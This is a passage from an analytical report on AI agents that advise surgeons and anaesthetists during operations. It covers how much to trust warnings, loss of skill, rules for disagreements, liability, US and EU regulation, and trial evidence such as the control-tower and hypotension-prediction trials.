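A surgeon would weigh a warning better knowing that only one in four of the agent's warnings has been right when the gallbladder is inflamed. The Bayesian calculation requires this figure, and using it avoids asking the agent to assess its own reliability. But clinicians may not ask for it. In the survey that preceded the trauma experiment, only 3 of 19 doctors wanted to see details of the model's performance, while 17 wanted its recommendation. Yet one surgical resident in the experiment complained of having no idea how accurate the AI was.

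There is little direct evidence that such a record improves decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the disappointing results for people working with AI come partly from neglecting how people learn. Many experiments give participants little chance to learn when the AI is right. Surgeons face the same problem if nobody tells them afterwards whether a warning was justified. If the operation continues without injury after a warning, the surgeon may never know whether the agent was wrong or the second look prevented an injury.

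The agent's record on similar operations will also include few cases. If the agent judged the anatomy correctly in 16 of 20 inflamed gallbladders, its success rate was 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. Defining "similar" more narrowly makes the record more relevant but less certain, because it leaves fewer cases. Hospitals would need to pool their cases and have experts review the recordings to establish who was right.

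The review of thyroid AI recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A surgical department could use these records to count how often the agent corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. The department should show surgeons these counts during training or planning. During the operation, the agent could summarize the record in a few words, such as "often wrong in inflamed tissue".

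### Loss of skill over the years

Relying heavily on the agent's advice, even when the advice deserves it, may weaken the surgeon's ability to judge it later. Sánchez reviews a study of this effect in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In examinations performed without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

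The 19 doctors were experienced and, like keyhole surgeons, worked from a live camera image. But the study did not randomise patients, and differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors lost skill or looked less carefully when the AI was off. The difference matters because doctors could correct a lapse of attention much faster than they could regain lost skill.

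A rough calculation suggests that some loss of skill can be worth accepting. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. If doctors working without the AI fall 6 points below their original rate, they still find adenomas in more colonoscopies overall as long as the AI is on in more than about 29% of them. The two studies involved different patients, so this is only an illustration.

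Loss of skill may be more dangerous in surgery, because an agent is most likely to fail when blood or smoke covers the camera or the anatomy is unusual, and surgeons most need their own skill in these operations. Surgeons who become worse at recognising the duct would also have more reason to follow the agent, even as they became less able to notice its mistakes.

Velicki and colleagues state that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery, though they consider it a plausible hazard of training. They recommend testing surgeons without AI, and simulating wrong prompts, corrupted data and conflicts between the software and what the surgeon finds. Experienced surgeons have already learned to find the ducts in fat and scar tissue, but a trainee who has always seen them in colour may never learn to, and may complete many successful operations before anyone notices.

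For trainees, a department could turn the overlay off during the dissection and switch it on for the check before clipping. But if there is good evidence that the overlay prevents injuries, withholding it from patients so that trainees can practise would be hard to justify. Trainees should then practise on a simulator or recorded operations, marking the ducts themselves before they see the agent's version.

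## What should happen when the agent and the surgeon disagree

A surgeon who trusts the agent the right amount will still often disagree with it. In the earlier example of a rare surgical error, only 7% of the agent's warnings were true, so a surgeon who judged each one perfectly would reject 93% of them. The team needs a rule that lets the surgeon dismiss most warnings quickly but still catches the few the surgeon wrongly dismisses.

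### The argument that the surgeon must have the final say

Surgeons generally expect to make the final decision. One said in a focus group that responsibility "at the end of the day falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon (Congdon, 2026, *AI in the OR*). SAGES, the American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, takes the same view in its June 2026 white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues). The usual argument is that the surgeon should decide because the surgeon sees the whole patient, is answerable for the result and can act at once.

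Unlike the agent, the surgeon has met the patient, knows what the patient agreed to, and can feel how the tissue responds to a pull. But the anaesthetist may know more about the patient's circulation, and the agent may have a scan that the surgeon last saw a week ago. The surgeon can also misread the anatomy. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who is so attached to a first reading of the anatomy that they dismiss a correct finding from an AI tool and cut the main bile duct. The surgeon's wide view is a good reason for the surgeon to weigh everyone's information, but that requires hearing the information before deciding.

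Being accountable gives the surgeon a strong reason to take care. But people hold the surgeon responsible largely because the surgeon decides, so justifying the surgeon's authority by that responsibility is partly circular. Fear of blame can also distort a decision, for example if a surgeon follows advice that seems wrong because doing so would be easier to defend. Others should be accountable too, and Leivaditis and colleagues warn against treating surgeons as a "liability sink" for failures they could not control.

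The surgeon's ability to act at once matters most in an emergency, such as a bleeding artery, when the team has no time for discussion. But before the first clip in a gallbladder removal, the patient is usually stable and a half-minute delay does little harm. Others can also stop the surgeon at that point. For example, a scrub nurse can hold back the clip applier.

The argument therefore supports letting the surgeon choose the next surgical step, because someone must choose and two people giving orders would be dangerous, but it doesn't support letting the surgeon refuse to look again when the patient can safely wait. The team can let more people call a pause because a pause, unlike a cut, can be reversed.

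None of this means that the agent should have the last word, because software still often misjudges the critical view. Leivaditis and colleagues reject two rules as too crude, one that the surgeon must always overrule the machine and the other that the most accurate model should decide.

### Four rules for a disagreement

Suppose the agent warns "possible main duct", but the surgeon still believes the structure is the cystic duct. Under the simplest rule, the surgeon decides silently. This takes no time, but nobody else can tell whether the surgeon considered the warning or didn't hear it.

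The surgeon could instead decide and give a reason, such as "I've followed it up to the gallbladder," which the assistant can compare with what is on the screen. But a surgeon misled by a visual illusion will also have a reason and sincerely believe it.

A brief check goes further because the team looks at the anatomy again. The surgeon takes the instrument off the duct, moves the camera, and goes through the three conditions of the critical view aloud with the assistant. The agent's warning triggers the check, but any team member can call for one. After the check, the surgeon decides. The "5-second rule", a compulsory pause without any AI, had good results, which gives some reason to expect this check to work.

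Consulting a second surgeon adds someone with the standing to disagree. It may also keep the patient under anaesthetic for ten more minutes, and at night nobody may be available. The second surgeon should look at the anatomy before hearing how the first surgeon identified the duct, or the same illusion may mislead them both.

The best rule depends on how likely the surgeon is to be wrong. Suppose again that cutting the main duct does 1,000 units of harm. If *p* is the chance of an error, the average benefit of a rule is

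*p* × (share of errors it reveals) × 1,000 − (cost of the rule)

With invented costs and success rates, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Cost | Errors revealed | Best when the chance of an error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon decides silently | 0 | 0% | below 0.5% |
| Surgeon states a reason | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| Brief check | 5 | 50% | 1.3% to 17.5% |
| Second surgeon | 40 | 70% | above 17.5% |

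If the estimated chance that the surgeon is wrong is 2%, a warning in inflamed tissue raises it to about 6%, which favours the brief check. If the estimate starts at 10%, the warning raises it to 25%, which favours calling in a second surgeon if one is nearby.

Nobody can do this calculation during an operation, so the team needs a rule agreed in advance. A sensible rule is to do the brief check first, because it may settle the disagreement. If doubt remains and the patient is stable, the surgeon calls a colleague. The surgeon then announces the decision and the reason for it.

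### Three hard cases

An artery near the gallbladder starts to bleed, and blood covers the view. The surgeon is sure the open clip is around the artery, but the agent says, "Stop. Possible main duct." There is no time for a second surgeon or a full check. If the surgeon decides alone, with or without stating a reason, they will close the clip.

The surgeon may also be able to press on the bleeding point with a swab or an instrument. This can slow the bleeding without permanently closing anything, and it gives the assistant time to clear the view so that the team can check the alarm. If pressure does not work, the surgeon should decide at once and the agent should not repeat itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the clip would be on the main duct, so that clipping would do 100 units of harm on average, while waiting would do 200. Clipping is then the right decision, even if the agent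 later turns out to have been correct.

Suppose the surgeon wants to continue a difficult dissection, but the agent estimates that the patient has lost a litre of blood and recommends a bailout procedure, and the anaesthetist agrees with the agent. If the surgeon decided silently, one person would overrule the colleague responsible for the patient's circulation.

The weight the surgeon gives to the anaesthetist's agreement with the agent should depend on what that agreement is based on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that continuing the operation is unsafe, and that the agent is four times as likely to give a warning when continuing is unsafe as when it is safe. The warning raises the chance to 31%. If the anaesthetist has independently reached the same view from the patient's pulse and blood pressure, and that evidence is equally strong, the chance rises to 64%. If the anaesthetist has only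 read the agent's estimate on the side screen, it stays at 31%. The surgeon should therefore ask what the anaesthetist is seeing apart from the agent's estimate.

Giving one person the final say does not suit this case well, because the surgeon is not the best judge of how much more bleeding the patient can tolerate. The anaesthetist should be able to call the check and insist that the surgeon control the bleeding before dissecting further, though the surgeon would still choose how. A second surgeon could help decide between complete and partial removal, but a second anaesthetist would be more useful on the blood loss.

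In one scenario, the agent gives no warning, the surgeon cuts the main duct, and the team notices only afterwards. A rule that applies only after the agent gives a warning would not have prevented this injury. The brief check could have prevented it only if the team made the check before every first clip, or if someone called for it without prompting from the agent. A surgical assistant with doubts might have kept quiet, assuming the agent would have noticed a problem.

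The hospital then has to find out why the agent was silent. It may have classified the anatomy as normal, or detected a danger but rated it below the threshold for speaking. The team may have silenced it during bleeding, or smoke may have blocked the camera's view. The remedy and the person who should answer for the failure differ in each case.

### Who answers for the harm

Hashimoto and colleagues divide the risks of surgical AI into those that come from the system itself, from the clinician who uses it, and from the hospital that deploys it. Their diagram of a bile duct injury has two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon, all of which have to line up before the patient comes to harm. They acknowledge that there is little legal precedent. They mostly discuss advice that a surgeon followed, but their principles extend to advice that was overridden or missing:

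| What happened | The surgeon may be liable if | The developer may be liable if | The hospital may be liable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon followed bad advice | a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised the mistake | poor design or testing caused the mistake | it used the agent on patients for whom nobody had tested it |
| The surgeon overrode good advice | a reasonably careful surgeon would have looked again | a design flaw made the warning hard to understand | it did not train the surgeon to use the agent |
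| The agent gave no advice | the surgeon skipped the usual check | it did not disclose that the agent often misses this danger | it failed to install an update or notice a fault |

A surgeon who injures a patient is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. Developers may use contracts to limit their liability or shift it to the hospital, so before buying an agent, a hospital should know who would pay for a software error.

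Public opinion matters because jurors come from the public. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey that asked members of the US public and physicians who should be liable for an error made with AI:

| Party held liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| AI vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| Healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because many respondents blamed more than one party. Both groups blamed the clinician most often, though physicians were more likely than the public to blame the vendor.

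Hashimoto and colleagues cite another survey of the public, about doctors who rejected an AI recommendation to depart from standard care. Rejecting the advice did not make these doctors any safer from blame if the patient did badly. A surgeon who did what most surgeons would have done might therefore still be blamed for ignoring the agent. But jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so a survey is an imperfect guide to their verdict.

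A warning about the main duct differs from the advice in that survey because standard care already requires the surgeon to look again before clipping. A surgeon who dismissed the warning without looking would depart from both the agent's advice and standard care.

### Whether recording overrides protects patients or encourages compliance

Leivaditis and colleagues recommend that when a final decision differs materially from the AI's recommendation, the clinician should document the difference and the reason in the patient's record. This helps later clinicians understand the decision and makes it easier to explain to the patient. It could also help the developer find and fix faults in the agent, such as an overlay on the wrong tube that leads surgeons to reject the same warning repeatedly.

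But a hospital that records only overrides makes it easier to follow advice than to reject it. A surgeon can accept a bad recommendation without writing anything, but has to justify rejecting it in a written explanation that a lawyer may later read. Leivaditis and colleagues themselves observe that supposedly advisory software can gain real power over decisions when a hospital's procedures make it difficult to deviate from the advice. *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, by Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues, reports interviews in which some surgical staff expected that using AI would protect them in a lawsuit and others feared that it would increase their liability.

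A fairer record would include every warning, whether the surgeon followed it, and whether it later proved correct. The software could automatically log the time, the image, and the few words the surgeon said, so that accepting and rejecting advice would take the same effort. The hospital should not judge surgeons by how often they override the agent. The perfect surgeon described at the start of this section would override 93% of warnings, and a manager who tried to lower that rate would be asking the surgeon to obey false alarms.

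Researchers could test in simulation whether recording overrides makes surgeons more likely to follow the agent's warnings. They would give every surgeon some correct and some incorrect warnings, and tell a randomly chosen half that the hospital would review their overrides. If that half followed more of the incorrect warnings but no more of the correct ones, the review would be harmful.

### How US and EU rules treat urgent surgical advice

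US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or patterns of signals from the body.
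2. It works with medical information, such as test results in the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It allows the clinician to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. An agent that warns about the main duct would therefore fail the fourth criterion, and it would also fail the first because it analyses video. It would be a medical device under FDA oversight, so the developer could still offer it but would have to meet the requirements for devices.

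The FDA can treat advice given before an operation differently from advice given during one. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if a clinician reviews the result. But it does intend to oversee software that predicts death during an operation from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate action. One surgical agent could contain both functions, and the FDA would then assess the device function under separate guidance for products with several functions.

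The guidance is not legally binding, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer could reasonably wonder whether the term applies when an agent, using only the patient's record, advises the anaesthetist on a transfusion that may be needed within the hour.

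In the EU, whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply depends on the type of product, not on how quickly the surgeon must decide. The requirements, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, cover AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

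Under the delayed timetable, if a developer puts an agent on the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk requirements will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until the requirements apply, a surgical agent still has to satisfy the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. Team-NB, an association of the organisations that certify medical devices in Europe, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. But the European Commission has separately proposed moving them too, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC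 proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The high-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission specifically extended them.

### What injury reports cannot show

A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found that most AI-enabled devices do not need to be tested on patients to get FDA authorisation. Their makers can instead cite previously authorised devices, including ones without AI. Problems may therefore first appear in reports from hospitals.

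The investigation centred on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

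That is about nine times as many reports per year as before, but the increase does not establish that AI made the operations more dangerous. The reports do not include the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Many reports lack detail, and no single report can establish the cause of an injury. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

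Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. About 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may be unrelated to AI, although a clinician who files a report may not know that software caused the problem.

Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence because they follow a recognised problem. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But a recall may concern a part of the device that does not use AI.

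Injury reports would be a particularly poor way to judge an agent that gives warnings. They leave out the injuries that a warning prevented, and a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct while the agent is silent may not think to report the agent. To estimate the risk, a hospital would need to compare injury rates among similar patients across all operations with and without the agent.

The surgeon's power to override the system protects a patient only when the surgeon has evidence from another source. In one of the TruDi lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon, according to his own records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The company denies the allegations in both suits. If the lawyer's account is accurate, the surgeon had no reason to override the system, because he was relying on it for the instrument's position. During a gallbladder removal, the assistant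 could provide a second source of evidence by continuing to watch the plain camera image while the surgeon uses the overlay.

### What SMART-OR asks of hospitals

SMART-OR (Systematic Methodology for AI Readiness and Translation in the Operating Room) is a framework for introducing AI that advises surgeons during operations. Lia and colleagues developed it from interviews and patient focus groups held between November 2023 and August 2024. They showed participants videos of GoNoGoNet, the model that colours safe and dangerous areas around the gallbladder, to give them a specific tool to respond to. Two researchers independently coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into five themes: intuitive design, adequate training, adaptability, ongoing support and buy-in. The team turned these themes into checklists for before, during and after a system's introduction, and revised the checklists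 after asking for feedback.

The results section lists 20 staff (ten surgeons, six nurses, two trainees and two engineers) and six patients, while the abstract gives 22 interviews and eight patients. On either count, this is a small study of opinions about a demonstration, and the researchers are still validating the framework in practice. None of the listed staff were anaesthetists, so the framework is a weak guide when the anaesthetist sides with the agent.

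Its practical requests are fairly specific:

| Area | What the hospital should provide |
|---|---|
| Surgeons | training on how the developer built and tested the system, where it fails, and what to do when it conflicts with their judgement |
| Nurses | practice in setting it up outside the operating room, and quick-reference cards for faults |
| Engineers | training in the system's architecture, network needs and maintenance |
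| Weeks 1–2 | support staff present at every operation |
| Weeks 3–4 | help available within minutes |
| Weeks 5–8 | scheduled check-ins, with extra help as needed |
| From month 3 | ordinary IT support, with a clear route for serious problems |

SMART-OR also recommends that hospitals let users choose how confident the system must be before it displays something. One surgeon wanted to see the overlay only at 90% confidence or higher. That threshold may suit a coloured overlay, because it keeps the image uncluttered, but it would be dangerous for warnings. By the earlier calculation, a warning that the main duct may be in the clip is worth giving at a probability of 2%. If each surgeon chose a different threshold, the nurses and assistants would also have trouble knowing what it meant when the agent gave no warning. The department should therefore set the threshold for grave warnings and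 let surgeons adjust only the display.

In the SAGES paper, Hashimoto and colleagues also want hospitals to have a committee that includes clinicians, AI experts and patients review each system, and to run regular audits to detect any decline in performance. They suggest certifying surgeons to use specific AI tools, since surgeons need to know both how to use a system and when it is likely to fail.

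SMART-OR calls for training on what to do when the AI and the surgeon disagree, but leaves the choice of rule to the hospital. A department could choose a rule and rehearse it with the whole team, including the anaesthetist. The simulated operations should include correct warnings, false warnings, and an injury that the agent misses. The instructor could also ask the most junior person in the room to call the check, because a nurse or trainee who has never stopped a senior surgeon in a simulation is unlikely to do so during a real operation.

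## Whether advice during surgery changes what happens to patients

A surgical team could rehearse every kind of disagreement with the agent and still find that its patients do no better than before. For a warning to help a patient, six things have to happen in order:

1. The agent detects the danger.
2. It speaks in time.
3. Someone who can act hears it.
4. That person believes it.
5. The team does something it would not otherwise have done.
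6. The change helps the patient.

The patient benefits only if all six steps succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time once the earlier ones had, the patient would benefit in only 26% of dangerous situations. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would increase that figure to only 33%, because any of the other five steps could still fail.

### Advice from a control tower

The closest thing to a large trial of a surgical adviser took place at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Clinicians in a remote suite, the Anesthesiology Control Tower, monitored data from dozens of operating rooms and advised the anaesthesia staff in them. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot trial, ACTFAST-3, which ran from April 2017 to June 2019.

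An anaesthesiologist led the suite, working with a study coordinator and one to three other clinicians. Their software used simple rules to raise alerts, for example when a patient's mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) fell below 65 mmHg. The clinicians silenced the alerts they thought unimportant and phoned or messaged the operating room about the others. They also read the records of high-risk patients and sent advice before any alert sounded.

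Each day, the researchers randomly chose which operating rooms would get the service. The clinicians watched the other rooms too, but were supposed to contact them only about immediate dangers, such as a patient receiving no anaesthetic. The analysis covered 12,980 patients with the service and 13,274 without it.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detect | the software raised about 126,000 alerts over the trial, few of them related to the main outcomes |
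| Speak | the clinicians contacted the room in 12.6% of operations with the service |
| Be heard and believed | not reported separately |
| Change an action | the clinicians reported a change in management in 4.6% of operations |
| Help the patient | no difference in either main outcome |

The main outcomes were whether patients were warm enough at the end of the operation and whether they avoided high blood sugar on arrival in the recovery area. With the service, 66.4% were warm enough, compared with 66.7% without it. In each group, 85.8% avoided high blood sugar.

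Much of the possible benefit was lost because the advisers seldom contacted the anaesthetist. Even when they did, they reported a change in management in only about 37% of operations. In the rest, the anaesthetist may have missed the message, rejected it or already dealt with the problem, but the main results do not distinguish between these explanations. The true share may be lower than 37%, because the advisers themselves judged whether their advice had changed anything.

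One result shows how a message can change what anaesthetists do without helping the patient. Anaesthetists with the service were more likely to measure blood sugar in diabetic patients when they should (68.7% against 63.8%). But measuring blood sugar does not lower it, and they were no more likely to give insulin according to the guidelines.

### How a real benefit can disappear in an average

Suppose the service halved the death rate among the 4.6% of patients whose management changed. In the group without the service, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days. If the 4.6% were at average risk, overall mortality would fall by

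0.046 × 0.5 × 1.8% ≈ 0.04 percentage points

That is about five lives among 12,980 patients. A trial would need about 1.6 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The patients whose management changed were probably sicker than average. If their risk of death was five times as high, halving it would save about 27 lives, but the trial would still need around 60,000 patients per group.

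The actual death rates were 1.5% with the service and 1.8% without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 33% fewer deaths to 11% more, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out a benefit of this size. Saving five lives might well justify the salaries of the suite's staff, but no hospital could tell from its death rate that it had saved them.

Shared staff may also have hidden some of the benefit. The same anaesthetists worked in both groups, sometimes on the same day, and knew which measures the researchers were studying. An anaesthetist reminded about blood sugar on Monday probably remembered it on Tuesday in a room without the service. ACTFAST-3 therefore measured what the messages added on a given day, but not anything the whole department learned from the service. Some measures also had little room for improvement. For example, 98.2% of patients in both groups missed no antibiotic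 dose.

### A trial with 71,927 operations

The full trial, TECTONICS, followed from July 2019 to January 2023. Its protocol, *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System*, shifted the main question from temperature and blood sugar to death and serious complications. King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, give these results:

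| Outcome | With the service | Without it | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |

None of the differences was significant, but the advisers delivered alerts about only 2,044 of the 35,302 patients in the service group (5.8%). If those patients were at average risk, preventing all their kidney injuries would have lowered the group's overall rate by only 5.8%. The confidence interval includes a fall of 8%, so a 5.8% fall might not have been significant either.

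TECTONICS is more informative about the advisers' reviews of whole cases, which covered 11,812 patients, a third of the group. To lower the overall rate of kidney injury by more than 8%, the reviews would have had to prevent about a quarter of the injuries among those patients. The trial's results therefore make a large benefit from case reviews unlikely, though a modest one is still possible.

### What these trials can show about an AI agent

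An AI agent would probably detect more and speak sooner than the ACTFAST-3 advisers in St. Louis. It could follow every operation continuously, whereas they had to read records in depth, which limited how much useful advice they could find. They also had no live sound or video from the operating rooms, so they could see a patient's blood pressure falling but not what the surgeon was about to clip.

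Anaesthetists might be less likely to believe the agent than the colleagues who advised them in St. Louis, whom they could question or argue with. Those colleagues also discarded most of the 126,000 alerts. An agent that passed on even a tenth of them would have sent more than 12,000 messages, enough to cause alert fatigue. King and colleagues suggest that machine learning could do more of the filtering, but in Periop ORACLE, the study of risk predictions within TECTONICS, the predictions did not clearly make reviewers more accurate.

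A change in treatment has the same effect on the patient whoever suggests it, so if correcting a slightly low temperature a few minutes earlier makes no difference to recovery, a better adviser won't improve recovery by prompting it. Both trials studied advice to anaesthesia staff, so they provide little evidence about whether a surgeon would heed a warning about a duct.

### Predicting low blood pressure

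Advising on blood pressure is easier than advising on a whole operation, because a sensor measures it continuously and anaesthetists can raise it within minutes with fluid or drugs. Patients whose blood pressure falls too low during surgery (hypotension) also have more kidney injuries and other complications afterwards.

An alarm that sounds once blood pressure is already low seems to add nothing. OR Manager, a publication for operating room managers, describes a trial in which anaesthetists received an extra alert for severe hypotension in 1,598 patients and none in 1,567. Blood pressure returned to normal in a median of one minute in both groups. The anaesthetists had presumably already noticed the problem on the monitor, so the extra alert was redundant.

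The Hypotension Prediction Index is a machine-learning algorithm that analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and estimates whether hypotension will occur in the next few minutes. The HYPE trial, which Ahmed and colleagues consider the strongest evidence in their review, tested such a warning system in 60 patients. The median time-weighted hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the system and 0.44 mmHg without it. This measure multiplies how far the pressure falls below 65 mmHg by how long it stays there, then divides by the length of the operation. In a 250-minute operation, a pressure 10 mmHg too low gives 0.44 if it lasts 11 minutes and 0.10 if it lasts two and a half.

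HYPE is good evidence that showing the anaesthetist a prediction can change the patient's blood pressure. It was much too small to show whether patients recovered better. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* later combined 11 randomised trials and confirmed that patients had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but found no significant difference in kidney injury.

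Individual trials have had similar results. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in heart anaesthesia, describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery. Guidance from the index reduced hypotension but did not reduce kidney injury, which occurred in 5 of 75 patients with it and 3 of 71 without it. Markers of kidney stress did not differ either. By contrast, the pilot trial in *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury* found lower levels of several markers of organ damage, but lower levels of blood markers don't necessarily mean fewer complications that patients would notice.

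*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) measured complications directly in 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Under its protocol, when the index rose above 80, the anaesthetist was to check other readings from the heart and blood vessels, identify the likely cause, and give fluid or a drug accordingly.

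| Result | With the index | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Anaesthetists acted on the index, since they gave more patients these drugs, but neither kidney injuries nor complications fell significantly. The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely the anaesthetists followed the protocol. The drugs may therefore have failed to prevent hypotension, or prevented it without benefiting the kidneys.

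The trial cannot rule out a useful effect. The researchers designed it to detect a drop in kidney injuries from 10% to 5%, and the confidence interval runs from 46% fewer injuries to 49% more. If the observed difference of 0.9 percentage points were real, confirming it would take about 12,000 patients per group. Nearly half of the patients in standard care also had advanced monitoring of the heart's output, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. But when the researchers excluded those patients, the standard-care group had slightly fewer kidney injuries than the group with the index (5.6% against 6.1%).

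Some of the extra treatment may do harm. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of operations on the aorta, found that patients whose anaesthetists used the index spent more time with high blood pressure. The study did not assign patients at random, but it offers a plausible explanation: anaesthetists respond to false alarms by giving drugs that patients do not need. A false alarm during bile duct surgery is less likely to cause harm directly, because it usually leads only to a second look.

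It is also unclear how much the machine learning adds. Blood pressure usually drifts down before it becomes dangerous, so an alarm set at 72 mmHg might give much the same warning as the index. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mulder and colleagues that found the index and a plain pressure threshold equally effective at predicting hypotension. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on how early the alert comes, how often it is right, and how many episodes it misses. The developer of any surgical agent should have to compare it in the same way with the simplest rule that could do the job.

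### Whether raising the pressure helps at all

Two larger trials tested whether more careful control of blood pressure, without prediction, helps patients. In the Dutch PRETREAT trial, reported in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), anaesthetists either followed their usual practice or aimed for a pressure of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, with higher targets for patients at higher risk of hypotension. The researchers stopped the trial after 3,247 of a planned 5,000 patients because recruiting more was unlikely to change the result.

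Six months after surgery, the patients' average disability score was 17.7 with the higher targets and 18.2 with usual care, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 5 points would not matter to patients, and the 95% interval for the difference was −1.9 to 0.9. This is a much firmer negative result than the others because the interval excludes a benefit large enough to matter. None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly.

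The IMPROVE-multi trial tested individual blood pressure targets for patients having major abdominal surgery. The targets did not reduce complications, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025). The summary quotes a commentary in which Legrand and colleagues urge researchers to look for the "true drivers" of risk instead of aiming for higher pressures.

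Neither trial shows that anaesthetists can ignore low blood pressure. Usual care in PRETREAT already aimed to keep the pressure above 65 mmHg, so the trial tested whether aiming higher helps. Together, the trials offer a likely explanation for the prediction index's disappointing results. Sicker patients tend to have both lower pressures and more complications, so low pressure can be associated with complications even if preventing a brief dip does not protect the kidneys.

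In *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025) reach a similarly cautious conclusion from the trials in abdominal surgery. They found less hypotension with the index but considered its clinical relevance uncertain, partly because the anaesthetists knew which group each patient was in.

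A warning about the main bile duct has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a blood-pressure warning. Detection is still poor, and a surgeon under a visual illusion may not believe the warning. But the right action almost certainly helps the patient, because a surgeon who does not cut the main duct avoids the most serious injury. This is a reason to expect a duct warning to help patients more than a blood-pressure warning, provided that developers can make it accurate and surgeons listen.

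### Highlighting tissue in hernia repair

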